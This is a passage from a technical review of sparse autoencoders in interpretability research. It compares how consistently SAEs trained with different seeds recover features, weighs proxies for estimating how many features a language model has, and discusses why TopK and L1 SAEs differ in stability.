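PW-MCC can also change when recovery does not. In the appendix experiment with 800 features, 80 latents and three seeds, Song and colleagues divided the features into equally common clusters:

| Clusters | GT-MCC | PW-MCC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.742 | 0.621 |
| 10 | 0.747 | 0.634 |
| 50 | 0.740 | 0.651 |
| 100 | 0.746 | 0.665 |

Agreement between seeds rose steadily while recovery stayed the same. With 100 clusters, every data point activates all eight features of one cluster, so the data lie in 100 eight-dimensional subspaces. Training runs with different seeds may have found these subspaces more consistently without getting closer to the planted directions.

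### When k is wrong

Song and colleagues recommend using PW-MCC to choose k, by training SAEs with several values of k and looking for the region where seeds agree. Their main argument is that both scores fall when k is too small or too large. However, they warn in their appendix that high PW-MCC with poor reconstruction may mean that k is too low and the seeds consistently find an incomplete set of features. If so, agreement between seeds could peak when k is too small, and choosing k at the peak would be a mistake.

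Song and colleagues report only GT-MCC for the experiment behind the advice, and it peaked at the correct k. PW-MCC for the same SAEs would show whether agreement between seeds peaks there too. Even that would be a weak test, because two random dictionaries of 40 directions in eight dimensions already agree at about 0.71, which leaves little room between failure and success.

They also warn that low PW-MCC with acceptable reconstruction may mean that k is too high. The redundant dictionary gives the same combination when k is correct and J is too large. A user who knows neither G nor k would need to vary both J and k to tell which is too large.

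### Directions and codes

PW-MCC compares only the decoder's directions. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that these may be fairly stable between runs while the codes (the latent values the encoder computes for each input) often are not. Two SAEs could then have similar decoder directions but different active latents for the same sentence. The paper therefore calls an SAE identifiable only if independent training runs on unlimited data are guaranteed to give approximately the same dictionary and codes, apart from the order and sign of the latents. Someone who uses latents as detectors needs the codes to agree, and a high PW-MCC doesn't establish that.

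The peer-reviewed version by Song and colleagues is more cautious than the 2025 preprint about what agreement proves. They treat high PW-MCC on a language model as evidence of approximate consistency, not as a formal guarantee that the features are identifiable. They also warn that consistent dictionaries can still produce plausible explanations that do not reflect how the model works, and recommend testing for this separately.

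## Estimating how many features a real model has

Agreement between dictionaries can be measured without planted features, so it can also serve as a clue to the right dictionary size for a real model, where nobody knows G. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022), in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, tested this proxy and two others on their planted data. They wanted measures that would point to the settings they already knew were right, J = G = 512 and a penalty coefficient α between about 0.03 and 0.3. They reasoned that any one proxy might be misleading on real activations, so having three to compare would help.

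### Three proxies for the right size

The first proxy is the appearance of dead latents. Under an L1 penalty, a latent with no feature of its own increases the penalty more than it reduces reconstruction error, so training tends to push it to zero. Sharkey and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it had stayed at zero for the last 128,000 data points (500 batches of 256). On planted data, almost no latents died while J was at or below G. They began to die when either the dictionary or the penalty became too large. The largest dictionary and strongest penalty without dead latents were J = 512 and α = 0.177, and both values were correct.

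The second proxy uses the loss. Reconstruction error alone doesn't show how well the autoencoder recovered the features. But as the L1 penalty α rose, the error stayed roughly level and then jumped. The L1 term also stayed level before falling to zero, and recovery was good at values of α where both were level. If the dictionary size J is too small, there should be no level stretch, because any extra sparsity makes the reconstruction worse. To compare sizes, the team put the two losses on a common scale and added them. They found it harder to identify the right size from this sum than the right penalty.

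The third proxy is the MMCS between each dictionary and the larger ones in the same sweep, averaged over the latents of the smaller dictionary. The reasoning is that a dictionary can be wrong in many ways but right in only one, so two dictionaries are unlikely to agree unless both are right. The team distinguished four cases:

- Both dictionaries have the right size. Both learn the planted features, and the score is as high as it can be.
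- The smaller one is too small. It learns blends of features, or only the most common features, and the score falls.
- Only the larger one is too large. Its surplus latents are dead or duplicates, and the score ignores them because it looks only for best matches.
- Both are too large. The surplus latents in the smaller dictionary have no real partner in the larger one, and the score falls.

The score should therefore peak when the smaller dictionary has exactly G latents, and on planted data it did.

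The second case depends on blending. If a small dictionary learned exact copies of the most common features, each of them would have a perfect partner in the larger dictionary, and the score would still be 1. The curve would then be flat up to G and fall only beyond it. For an ideal SAE on the 2022 data (G = 512, d = 256), with surplus latents that point in random directions, it would look like this:

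| Smaller dictionary, J | Larger dictionary | Average best match | Latents with a true match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 512 | 1 | 256 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 1 | 512 |
| 1,024 | 2,048 | 0.61 | 512 |
| 2,048 | 4,096 | 0.42 | 512 |
| 4,096 | 8,192 | 0.33 | 512 |

The last column would be a better guide than the average, because it stops growing at G whether or not small dictionaries blend features.

### The first estimate on a language model

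The team then trained SAEs on a six-layer language model of their own with 31 million parameters. The SAEs read activations from its MLPs, the blocks of neurons inside each layer, which had 1,024 dimensions. The results did not look like the planted data:

- No latents died, even in the largest dictionary, which had 102,400.
- The loss fell sharply at around 1,024 latents and had a flat region near 32,000, but no clear peak.
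- The similarity between dictionaries of different sizes never exceeded about 0.4.

Taken at face value, the first result means that J had not passed G, so the layer represents more than 100,000 features. Sharkey and colleagues called the evidence very weak, but they did not find the number absurd, since the model's vocabulary alone had about 50,000 tokens. They described it as more than 400 features per dimension of the residual stream, the 256-dimensional running total that every layer reads from and adds to. The number is 100 per dimension of the MLP activations, which are what the SAEs read.

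The form of the loss weakens the estimate further, because the effective penalty, λ = αd/J, shrinks as J grows. It was α/2 on the planted data at J = 512, but it is α/100 for the largest dictionary, with 102,400 latents in 1,024 dimensions. At the same α, the penalty is therefore a fiftieth of what it was on the planted data, so fewer latents would die even if most were surplus.

The criterion for a live latent was also lenient. In the language-model experiments, a latent counted as alive if it had activated at least once in the last 3,000 batches, or about 768,000 tokens, so a single response to noise would be enough.

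The average similarity is also ambiguous, as MMCS averages generally are. The chance level is about 0.14 in 1,024 dimensions, so a score of 0.4 could mean that three latents in ten had a perfect match and the rest matched at chance, or that every latent had a mediocre match. Readers therefore asked for the full distribution of matches.

Sharkey and colleagues listed several possible causes for the mismatch with the planted data. The dictionaries might have been too small or the training too short. Real activations might contain noise that no feature explains, or a feature might be a spread of nearby directions instead of a single one. Their planted directions could also have negative entries, while MLP activations are mostly positive.

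### A smaller model and more training

In early 2023, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge repeated the comparison with a much smaller model. *Minor sparse coding update* describes a six-layer transformer with 16 residual dimensions and 64 MLP neurons per layer. The team also made the planted data harder by putting 512 features into 64 dimensions, or eight per dimension instead of the original two. The feature frequencies now followed a power law.

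This time the plots for the planted data and the language model looked much more alike. The team suspected that the earlier mismatch had come from severely undertrained SAEs. They estimated, "very, very tentatively", that the layer had between 512 and 1,024 features, or 8 to 16 per MLP neuron. By labelling some latents by hand, they estimated that about 600 each responded to one easily named concept, such as the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr".

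Undertraining is a plausible explanation for the 2022 results. The team had stored about 15 million activations from the large model, or about 150 for each latent in the biggest dictionary. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) later used 8 billion activations in *Towards Monosemanticity* for dictionaries of up to 131,072 latents, about 61,000 per latent, and found that more data made latents sharper and easier to interpret. But the switches to a smaller model, harder planted data and new frequencies all came at about the same time, so we can't tell from the improved resemblance which change mattered.

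The estimate also relies on the language model's resemblance to a single planted setting, which had 512 features in a space with as many dimensions as the MLP. Planted data with 2,000 features might have resembled the language model too. The team listed testing higher ratios of features to dimensions as a next step.

The count of 600 named latents measures something slightly different from G. The slides list a random sample of 31 latents, and the team marked six of them as responding, or possibly responding, to several unrelated things and one as possibly broken. Two of the others have overlapping labels, one for units of time or distance and the other for small units of distance or the word "minimum". Anyone counting labels has to decide whether such a pair is one feature or two.

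### Two groups of latents

Cunningham and Riggs replicated the language-model work in 2023 on a transformer with 32 residual dimensions and 128 MLP neurons per layer. When they plotted the distribution of matches, it had two peaks, which the 2022 average had obscured. Some latents had an almost identical partner in larger dictionaries, while the others had a best cosine similarity of about 0.25 to 0.4. Robert Huben showed by simulation that random directions produce the lower peak, which agrees with the chance level of 0.33 calculated earlier for 4,096 random directions in 128 dimensions.

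At J = 512, most latents belonged to the shared group. At 2,048, most had no counterpart in the dictionary of 4,096, though the SAE never used many of these. The shared group was still larger at 2,048 than at 512, so the average in the third proxy fell because of the added unmatched latents, not a loss of matched ones.

On ideal planted data, the shared group would stop growing at G. In this model it did not visibly stop, so the replication gives evidence that a dictionary of 512 was too small but no estimate of G. Longer training also raised the number of latents with a cosine above 0.9, so the size of the shared group at any J depends on how long the SAEs trained.

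All of these estimates assume that an SAE of the right size recovers the features. SAEs did so on the 2022 planted data, but those with J = G often fail on harder data. The dictionaries are then wrong in different ways, so the similarity score stays low at every size and has no peak at G. The low similarity in the 31-million-parameter model could mean that the dictionaries were too small or that recovery failed at every size.

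High similarity can also mislead, because some shared latents may blend a parent feature with its child, as in the nested example in the previous section.

### Dead latents with other causes

A dictionary can have many dead latents even when it is too small. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) trained SAEs with identical settings on different models. Almost no latents died on GPT-2, but 72% died on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules. On ESM3, a protein language model, the share ranged from 20% to 80% across layers.

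They trace the difference to the average activation μ. Some networks have a few dimensions with large values that hardly change from one input to the next. Before training, the value of latent i, before the ReLU, is

$$e_i \cdot x = \underbrace{e_i \cdot \mu}_{\text{constant}} + \underbrace{e_i \cdot (x-\mu)}_{\text{varies with the input}}$$

where e_i holds its encoder weights. If μ is large, the constant part dominates. A latent whose weights point away from μ is negative on every input, so it never activates and gets no gradient. Simon and colleagues measure the problem by γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖, where σ holds the standard deviation of each dimension, and derive the share of latents that start out dead in this way:

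$$P(\text{dead}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and C is about 4.26 when 100,000 inputs are checked. The formula gives about one latent in 100,000 for γ = 1, about 20% for γ = 5, and about 39% for γ = 15, which is roughly the γ of AlphaFold3. The formula does not contain J or G.

TopK SAEs lose more latents because a latent must also rank among the k largest on at least one input. Dictionary size J affects that formula only through the ratio k/J. With k = 64, J = 8,192 and γ = 15, the formula gives 98% dead latents, and the AlphaFold3 SAE also started with 98% dead. Subtracting μ from the activations reduced this to under 5%. For ESM3, the same subtraction reduced dead latents at the start of training from 83% to nearly zero, and the resulting SAE recovered more biological concepts than an uncorrected one with four times as many latents.

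If 70% of a dictionary's 32,000 latents were dead, the first proxy would suggest that the network has fewer than 10,000 features. The same dictionary with μ subtracted might have almost no dead latents, although the network is unchanged. This mechanism can't explain why no latents died in the 2022 language model, since it only adds dead latents.

Planted data provide another counterexample. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found dead latents in BatchTopK and especially Matryoshka SAEs when L0 was as low as 15, even though the data had four planted features for every latent. Those latents did activate occasionally, but too rarely to count as alive. The L1 SAEs did not have this problem as long as the penalty rose gradually at the start of training, and matching pursuit never had any dead latents. The number of dead latents therefore depends on the type of SAE as well as on J and G.

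Some newer training methods revive dead latents. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset them to match data points that the SAE reconstructs badly, and many TopK SAEs use an extra loss term with a similar purpose. An SAE trained this way may therefore end with few dead latents at any size.

### New features or finer divisions

The proxies all assume that there is one correct size. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs converge on a canonical set of features, meaning one that is unique, complete and atomic (impossible to break into smaller parts). They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small, doubling the size each time from 768 to 98,304 latents.

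Their first method, SAE stitching, moves latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measures the effect on reconstruction error. Adding a latent usually reduces the error if its cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE is below 0.7, so it carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. Leask and colleagues call these latents novel. A latent with a closer match usually increases the error because the reconstruction then includes the same information twice, so they have to remove the matching latents from the smaller SAE before adding it.

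Of the 1,536 latents in the larger SAE, 657 had no close match among the 768 in the smaller one. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterpart had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. Adding these 657 latents to the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10%, compared with 18% for switching to the full larger SAE. The other 879 latents had close matches, but some must share a match because the smaller SAE has only 768 latents. The larger SAE had therefore also divided or recombined what the smaller one had learned.

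On ideal planted data, these two kinds of growth would occur at different sizes. Below G each extra latent would be a new feature, and above G every extra latent would be surplus. In GPT-2 they occurred together in each of the four transitions that Leask and colleagues traced, from 768 up to 12,288 latents. The reconstruction error doesn't reveal a special size either:

| J | Average active latents (L0) | Squared error | Reduction from the previous size |
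|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 | 18% |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 15% |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | 14% |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 10% |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 | 9% |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 9% |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 6% |

Each doubling of the dictionary size reduces the error by less than the one before, but the improvement doesn't suddenly stop at any size. A model with a fixed number of features, G, whose frequencies follow a power law could produce the same smooth curve, because the last features learned would be too rare to affect the error. So we can't tell from the curve whether a model has a large G or no fixed number of features.

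The second method was a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE. Leask and colleagues trained theirs on the 49,152 directions of one large SAE, with a dictionary of 2,304 meta-latents, about four of which were active for each direction. A latent for Albert Einstein, for example, split into meta-latents including those for science, famous people, Germany, and words starting with a capital E. The meta-latents resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size, which suggests that many latents in large SAEs are combinations of latents from small ones.

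The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the directions. Four directions picked from a random dictionary of that size would explain less than 10%, so the structure is real. The remaining 45% may be unexplained because the latents of a large SAE are part combination and part new information, or because the meta-SAE had too little data, with only 49,152 examples.

### Why the loss rewards combinations

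Leask and colleagues illustrate the problem with coloured shapes. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes with six directions, all at right angles, and each input has one colour and one shape. The correct dictionary would have six latents, with two active on each input. An SAE with nine latents could instead give each combination, such as "blue square", its own latent, so that only one is active on each input.

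If both features have strength 1, the activation has length √2 ≈ 1.41. The L1 penalty is 2 for the six-latent dictionary and 1.41 for the nine-latent dictionary, and their reconstructions are the same. The larger dictionary therefore has the lower loss, although it contains none of the six features. None of its latents are dead, so the first proxy would give an estimate of nine or more for G, although G is six.

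The GPT-2 results therefore undermine the use of SAEs to find the number of features in a model, but they don't prove that GPT-2 lacks a definite number. An SAE's training objective can also favor learning nine features from a network with exactly six. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and note that they studied only two language models and no very large SAEs. They recommend trying several sizes and keeping the one that works best for the task. When they used a single latent to classify text, the best size varied by dataset.

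### Features that fill a surface

Counting features also assumes that each feature is a single direction. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, allow a feature to occupy several dimensions, so its values can form a curve or surface, called a manifold. In their simplest experiment, they trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty to reconstruct points on a circle. The SAEs could lower the loss slightly by covering the circle with more and more latents, each active on a smaller arc.

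The reason for "slightly" can be worked out. With n directions spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, the two nearest directions can reconstruct any point exactly. The average L1 cost is then tan(π/n)/(π/n). A TopK SAE with k = 1 would use only the nearest direction and leave some error:

| Latents on the circle | L1 cost, two latents active | Squared error, one latent active |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.27 | 0.182 |
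| 8 | 1.05 | 0.050 |
| 16 | 1.013 | 0.013 |
| 32 | 1.003 | 0.003 |

Both columns keep improving as n grows, although the gains soon become tiny. The count here could be one feature, two dimensions or 32 latents, depending on how a feature is defined, and a larger dictionary would always use more latents.

These latents compete with latents for rare features. Going from 16 to 32 latents for the circle reduces squared error by about 0.0006 per added latent each time the circle is active. A latent for a new one-directional feature of strength 1 reduces it by about 1 each time that feature is active. If the circle is active on one token in 100, an SAE with k = 1 would reduce error more by adding these latents than by learning any feature rarer than about one token in 170,000. An SAE can therefore keep growing without having found all the features.

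The count may also describe the data instead of the network. Suppose a network stores two continuous variables, how tree-like something is and how large it is. Trees, bushes and houses would have different combinations of these values, and a large enough SAE could give each kind of object its own latent. The number of latents would then reflect how many kinds of object appear in the text, even though the network stores only two variables.

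### Choosing a size by description length

Another way to choose J is to find the dictionary that gives the shortest description of the data, counting the dictionary itself, the active latents and their strengths for each data point, and the remaining error. If the dictionary is too small, the description gets longer because the errors are large, and if it is too large, the dictionary itself takes more space to describe. Bricken and colleagues started with an information-based measure of this general kind to judge whether an SAE was working, but they had found no satisfactory measure by the time they published.

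The bits needed to store the dictionary are spread over all the data, so they add very little per data point at the scale of modern training. A dictionary of 131,072 directions with 512 entries each, at 16 bits per entry, takes about 1.07 billion bits. Over 8 billion data points, that is about 0.13 bits per point, far too little to discourage surplus latents.

The other difficulty is that the answer depends on how the description encodes the active latents. In the example with coloured shapes, every input has exactly one colour and one shape. A code that uses this fact needs log₂3 + log₂3 ≈ 3.17 bits per input for the six-latent dictionary and log₂9 ≈ 3.17 bits for the nine-latent one. The correct six-latent dictionary then gives the shorter total description, because the dictionary itself takes fewer bits to describe. But a simpler code that treats each latent as an independent on-off switch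 needs 5.5 bits for six latents and 4.5 for nine, so it favours the combinations. Description length can favour the true features, but only with a code that already reflects how they depend on one another.

Scaling laws give a more practical criterion. They describe how the loss falls as J and the amount of training grow, so a researcher can choose the best dictionary size for a given computing budget. Anthropic used them in 2024 to guide SAE training on its Claude 3 Sonnet model. The resulting size depends on the budget, so it isn't an estimate of how many features the model has.

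### Larger dictionaries and rarer concepts

Anthropic trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet. It hasn't published the dimension of the model's activations, so the number of latents per dimension has to be estimated. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* estimates 83, 333 and 2,833, assuming about 12,000 dimensions, as in GPT-3. Another commenter thought a dimension of about 8,200 was more likely, which would raise the largest ratio to more than 4,000.

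The Anthropic team reported that the rarer a concept is, the larger a dictionary generally has to be to contain a latent for it. For example, a larger dictionary had latents for particular chemical elements that a smaller one lacked. This fits the planted-data result that SAEs learn common features first.

Suppose that the frequency of the i-th most common concept is proportional to 1/i and that an SAE learns concepts from most to least common. Doubling the dictionary size J then doubles the number of concepts learned and halves the frequency of the rarest one. This continues until the remaining concepts are too rare to learn from the training data, though more data would let the SAE learn rarer ones. On this view, a count of the model's features has to specify a minimum frequency, such as once in a million tokens. A sweep over J would measure how rare the learned concepts are at each size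 instead of converging on one number.

### What interference reveals about the count

The overlap between features might also help estimate how many there are (G), because they must overlap more when more of them share the same space. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compare the average overlap between nearest neighbours in their benchmark, about 0.15, with the overlap they would expect in Gemma-2-2B if it had a billion features. Gemma-2-2B is a small open model from Google with roughly 2,000 dimensions.

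The comparison is meant to show that the benchmark has a realistic amount of interference. It isn't an estimate that Gemma has a billion features, and the formula can't easily be used to make one. The overlap grows only with the square root of the logarithm of G. Reversing the rule of thumb from earlier gives

$$G \approx e^{\,d t^2/2}$$

where t is the typical overlap with the nearest neighbour. For d = 2,000 the result is extremely sensitive to t:

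| Overlap t | Implied number of features |
|---|---|
| 0.13 | 22 million |
| 0.14 | 330 million |
| 0.15 | 6 billion |
| 0.16 | 130 billion |

A change of 0.01 in the overlap multiplies the count by about 15 to 20. Measuring t would also require knowing the true directions, which the SAE is supposed to find. In larger models, geometry limits the number of features even less. By the exact formula, 10 trillion random directions overlap by less than 0.1 once d reaches 6,000. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso accordingly say they don't know how many features a synthetic model should have to match a real one.

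## Agreement between training seeds on language models

Three studies have measured in detail how much SAEs trained on language models agree across seeds. Their main results range from 30% of latents shared between two seeds to an average similarity of 0.80, and their findings differ on which type of SAE is more consistent across seeds.

### Three measurements

Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of one MLP in Pythia-160M, a small open model. Each SAE saw 8 billion tokens. They paired the latents of two seeds once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. By this standard, two seeds shared 42% of their latents. On Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, SAEs with 131,072 latents shared 30%.

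They then trained seven more seeds on Pythia-160M, for a total of nine. About 35% of the latents in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added seeds, and a power law with a constant offset fit the decline much better than one without an offset. The offset suggests that some latents would remain unique to their run no matter how many seeds they compared.

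Song and colleagues also used Pythia-160M, but read the residual stream after layer 8. They trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on 500 million tokens, using three seeds, and measured a PW-MCC of 0.82. On Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents and two seeds, the PW-MCC was 0.79. They summarise these results as about 0.80.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* uses by far the most seeds, with 96 TopK SAEs trained on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and k = 64. As in the paper's planted experiment, a latent counted as reappearing in another run if it had a match there with a cosine of at least 0.7. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of runs, but few latents were close to that average. About 52% reappeared in at least 95% of runs, which the paper calls stable, and 10% reappeared in at most 5%, which it calls unstable.

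### Why 30% and 0.80 can both hold

Part of the gap between 30% and 0.80 comes from the scores. Paulo and Belrose report the share of latents above a threshold, while PW-MCC is an average cosine that gives partial credit to poor matches. In the Pythia-160M SAEs of Paulo and Belrose, latents whose two pairings disagreed still had an average cosine of 0.33. If shared latents agree at about 0.9 and the rest at 0.33, a share of 30% corresponds to an average of

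$$0.30 \times 0.9 + 0.70 \times 0.33 \approx 0.50$$

That is still far below 0.80, so the SAEs themselves must also differ. In one comparison of two TopK SAEs by Song and colleagues, 83% of the matched pairs had a cosine above 0.58. Given the overall average of 0.82, at least 54% of all pairs must have been above 0.7. Paulo and Belrose's decoder threshold alone would therefore give a share between 54% and 83%, well above their 42% and 30%. Their encoder condition would lower it somewhat.

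The remaining gap has several possible causes. The Llama SAEs had eight times as many latents as the Pythia SAEs of Song and colleagues and were trained on a much larger model. Paulo and Belrose also found that longer training raises the overlap. But training length can't explain the Pythia results, because Paulo and Belrose's Pythia SAEs were trained on 16 times as many tokens as those of Song and colleagues and still agreed less across seeds.

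The choice of k probably explains more. Song and colleagues tried several settings for each type of SAE and reported the one with the highest PW-MCC, so their figures are best cases rather than typical results. For TopK on Pythia-160M, the best k was 20, the smallest value they tried. The other two studies also found that agreement falls as k rises. On GPT-2, raising k from 32 to 80 lowered the stable share from 62% to 50%, while explained variance rose from 0.86 to 0.90.

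Some advice is to choose k from the region where seeds agree most. On Pythia-160M, a user who did this would have ended up at the edge of the range, with no indication of where the true k lies. On Gemma-2-2B, agreement was highest at k = 80, inside the range, so following the advice would at least have led to a definite value.

### The effect of dictionary size

Paulo and Belrose found that a larger dictionary lowers the overlap between seeds when everything else stays the same, and they conclude that SAEs seem to diverge with scale. Song and colleagues didn't vary dictionary size alone. Their larger dictionary scored slightly lower than the smaller one, but it was on a different model.

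*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* compares three dictionary sizes on three layers of each of three models, and the results don't all point the same way. Here are five of the nine cases:

| Model and layer | Unstable, J = 16,384 | Unstable, J = 65,536 | Stable, J = 16,384 | Stable, J = 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 21.9% | 8.8% | 33.9% | 38.7% |
| GPT-2, layer 7 | 8.0% | 5.1% | 44.7% | 43.2% |
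| GPT-2, layer 10 | 3.1% | 4.0% | 48.4% | 43.3% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 6.2% | 46.8% | 51.3% | 31.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 7 | 4.2% | 2.1% | 65.3% | 58.8% |

The stable share fell in seven of the nine cases, which supports Paulo and Belrose. The unstable share rose in five and fell in four. Small changes in this table may mean little, because the shares for GPT-2 layer 7 at J = 16,384 are 45% stable and 8% unstable here but 52% and 10% in the main experiment. The jump to 47% on Pythia-160M is too large to explain this way, and looks more like a training failure than a gradual effect of size.

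The number of stable latents is more informative than the share. On GPT-2 layer 7 it was about 7,300 at J = 16,384, 14,400 at 32,768 and 28,300 at 65,536, so it almost doubled each time the dictionary size doubled. If the layer had a fixed set of features and SAEs recovered them reliably, the number should have levelled off. Some of the added latents may be finer divisions of the old ones, like those Leask, Bussmann and colleagues found when comparing SAEs of different sizes.

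A plateau in the number of latents that agree across seeds would be hard to interpret. *Beyond SAEs* reports that the number of latents with an average cross-seed cosine above 0.7 grew slowly or levelled off for most SAE types, particularly on image models. But it kept growing for ConSDL, which uses an iterative solver instead of an encoder. On the image model CLIP, with dictionaries of 12,288 latents, ConSDL had about 9,000 latents above that threshold and an L1 SAE had about 4,000. A plateau in the L1 count would therefore have reflected a limit of the method and not of the model.

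### Whether TopK or L1 SAEs are steadier

Song and colleagues found that TopK SAEs agreed most across seeds and ordinary L1 SAEs least:

| SAE type | PW-MCC, Pythia-160M | PW-MCC, Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gated | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Matryoshka | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| L1 | 0.47 | 0.57 |

(A Gated SAE uses separate parts of its encoder to decide whether a latent is active and how strongly.)

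The other two studies found the reverse. Paulo and Belrose report that L1 and Gated SAEs share more latents across seeds than TopK SAEs do, even at similar sparsity. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* gives these figures for GPT-2, with 16,384 latents:

| SAE type | L0 | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81% |
| L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76% |
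| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 62% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62% |

The paper describes this as a trade-off between stability and reconstruction, because the L1 SAE explains less variance at the same L0. But with almost three times as many active latents (91 versus 32), the L1 SAE explains about as much variance as the TopK SAE and is still more stable.

The conflict between the two studies is easy to miss because Song and colleagues cite the 30% overlap as a result for standard L1 SAEs, whereas Paulo and Belrose used TopK by default. Several differences between the studies could explain the conflict.

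The results may differ partly because the studies used different language models. Both comparisons that favoured L1 used GPT-2, while Song and colleagues used Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. Earlier work that found over 90% of latents shared between seeds also used L1 SAEs on GPT-2, with smaller dictionaries. L1 SAEs may be unusually consistent between seeds on GPT-2.

The training recipe may matter as much. On Pythia-160M, the L1 SAE with the highest PW-MCC used the strongest penalty that Song and colleagues tried, so a stronger one might have scored higher. Their L1 SAEs also had many more latents that almost never activated, and such latents lower the average because they barely move from their random starting directions. If the working latents agreed at 0.85 and the nearly dead ones at 0.2, a PW-MCC of 0.47 would mean that more than half of the dictionary was nearly dead. The 96-seed study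 trained with an extra loss term that revives dead latents, and its L1 SAEs can't have had many, because a dead latent would usually count as unstable.

The matching rule could also favour L1. *Beyond SAEs* found many duplicate latents in L1 SAEs and many dead ones in some of the TopK types. When several latents can match the same latent in another SAE, as in the 96-seed study, every duplicate counts as stable. This can't be the whole explanation, since Paulo and Belrose paired latents one to one and also found L1 more stable.

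*Beyond SAEs* compared six SAE types under one protocol, with three seeds each on two language models and two image models. No type was the most consistent across seeds in both directions and codes. The ranking seems to depend on the model, the penalty and the treatment of dead latents, so it isn't safe to conclude that one type is steadier than another in general.

### Which latents fail to recur

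All three studies found that latents which activate more often tend to recur more reliably. Song and colleagues measured this for TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, using the lower of the two activation rates in each matched pair:

| Activations per million tokens | Matched pairs | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200 to 27,000 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
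| 27,000 to 592,000 | 33 | 0.96 |

The trend has exceptions. Paulo and Belrose found a significant number of unshared latents that activated more often than the latents shared by all nine runs.

On GPT-2, unstable latents activated on 0.18% of tokens on average, and stable ones on 0.44%. There were about 1,600 unstable latents and 8,600 stable ones, so of the 64 latents active on a typical token, about three are unstable and 38 are stable. The rest belong to the group in between.

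*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* tests how much the unstable latents matter by removing randomly chosen latents from the reconstruction. It removes four unstable latents for every stable one to make up for their lower activity. Removing the unstable latents barely reduced explained variance, while removing the stable ones reduced it much more. GPT-2's next-token predictions showed the same pattern when the model ran on the altered reconstruction. The training loss therefore does little to favor one particular set of unstable directions.

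Stable and unstable latents also respond to different things. The researchers had a language model write a short explanation of each latent from the texts that activate it. Explanations of unstable latents mostly described spelling, such as words that start with "Tro" or contain "wr". Explanations of stable latents more often described phrases, grammatical roles or topics. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the explanations of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable latents. GPT-5 correctly classified 88 of 100 latents as stable or unstable from the explanations alone.

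A latent that appears in only one run can still be meaningful. Paulo and Belrose describe one that responds to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its explanation predicted its activations with a score of 0.87. The latent it was paired with in the other run had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10 and responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. Any single run probably misses some interpretable latents that another run would find.

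The directions of unstable latents also have structure, some of it shared between runs. In the GPT-2 experiment, they occupied about 59% to 65% as many effective dimensions as the 768 available, compared with 80% for an equal number of stable latents. The main subspace of the unstable directions in one run captured those of other runs almost as well as its own. Subspaces this large overlap a good deal by chance, though, since a random subspace with 450 of the 768 dimensions captures about 59% of any direction's squared length. A simple classifier provided stronger evidence, as it was trained to recognise unstable directions in one run and worked nearly as well on another.

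This fits the planted example in which 20 features share a plane and each seed divides the plane differently. The researchers caution that the example shows one way instability can arise and doesn't prove that every unstable latent in a real model has that cause.

More training removes only part of the instability. As the researchers increased training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell and then levelled off at about 8%. The stable share was still rising slowly at the end.

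### Random networks and frozen directions

SAEs trained on a transformer's activations could agree between seeds even if the transformer had learned nothing. To test this, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable latents fell sharply, leaving most latents unstable, which is good evidence that stable latents reflect something the trained network has learned. Automatic explanations could still score highly on the random network, so explanation scores can miss a difference that agreement between seeds detects.

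Korznikov and colleagues raise the opposite worry, that SAEs on a trained network may learn less than they seem to. They noticed that the reconstruction loss levels off early in training while the decoder directions are still close to their random starting points. To find out how much the learned directions matter, they trained three restricted versions of ordinary SAEs:

- A frozen decoder, whose directions keep their random starting values.
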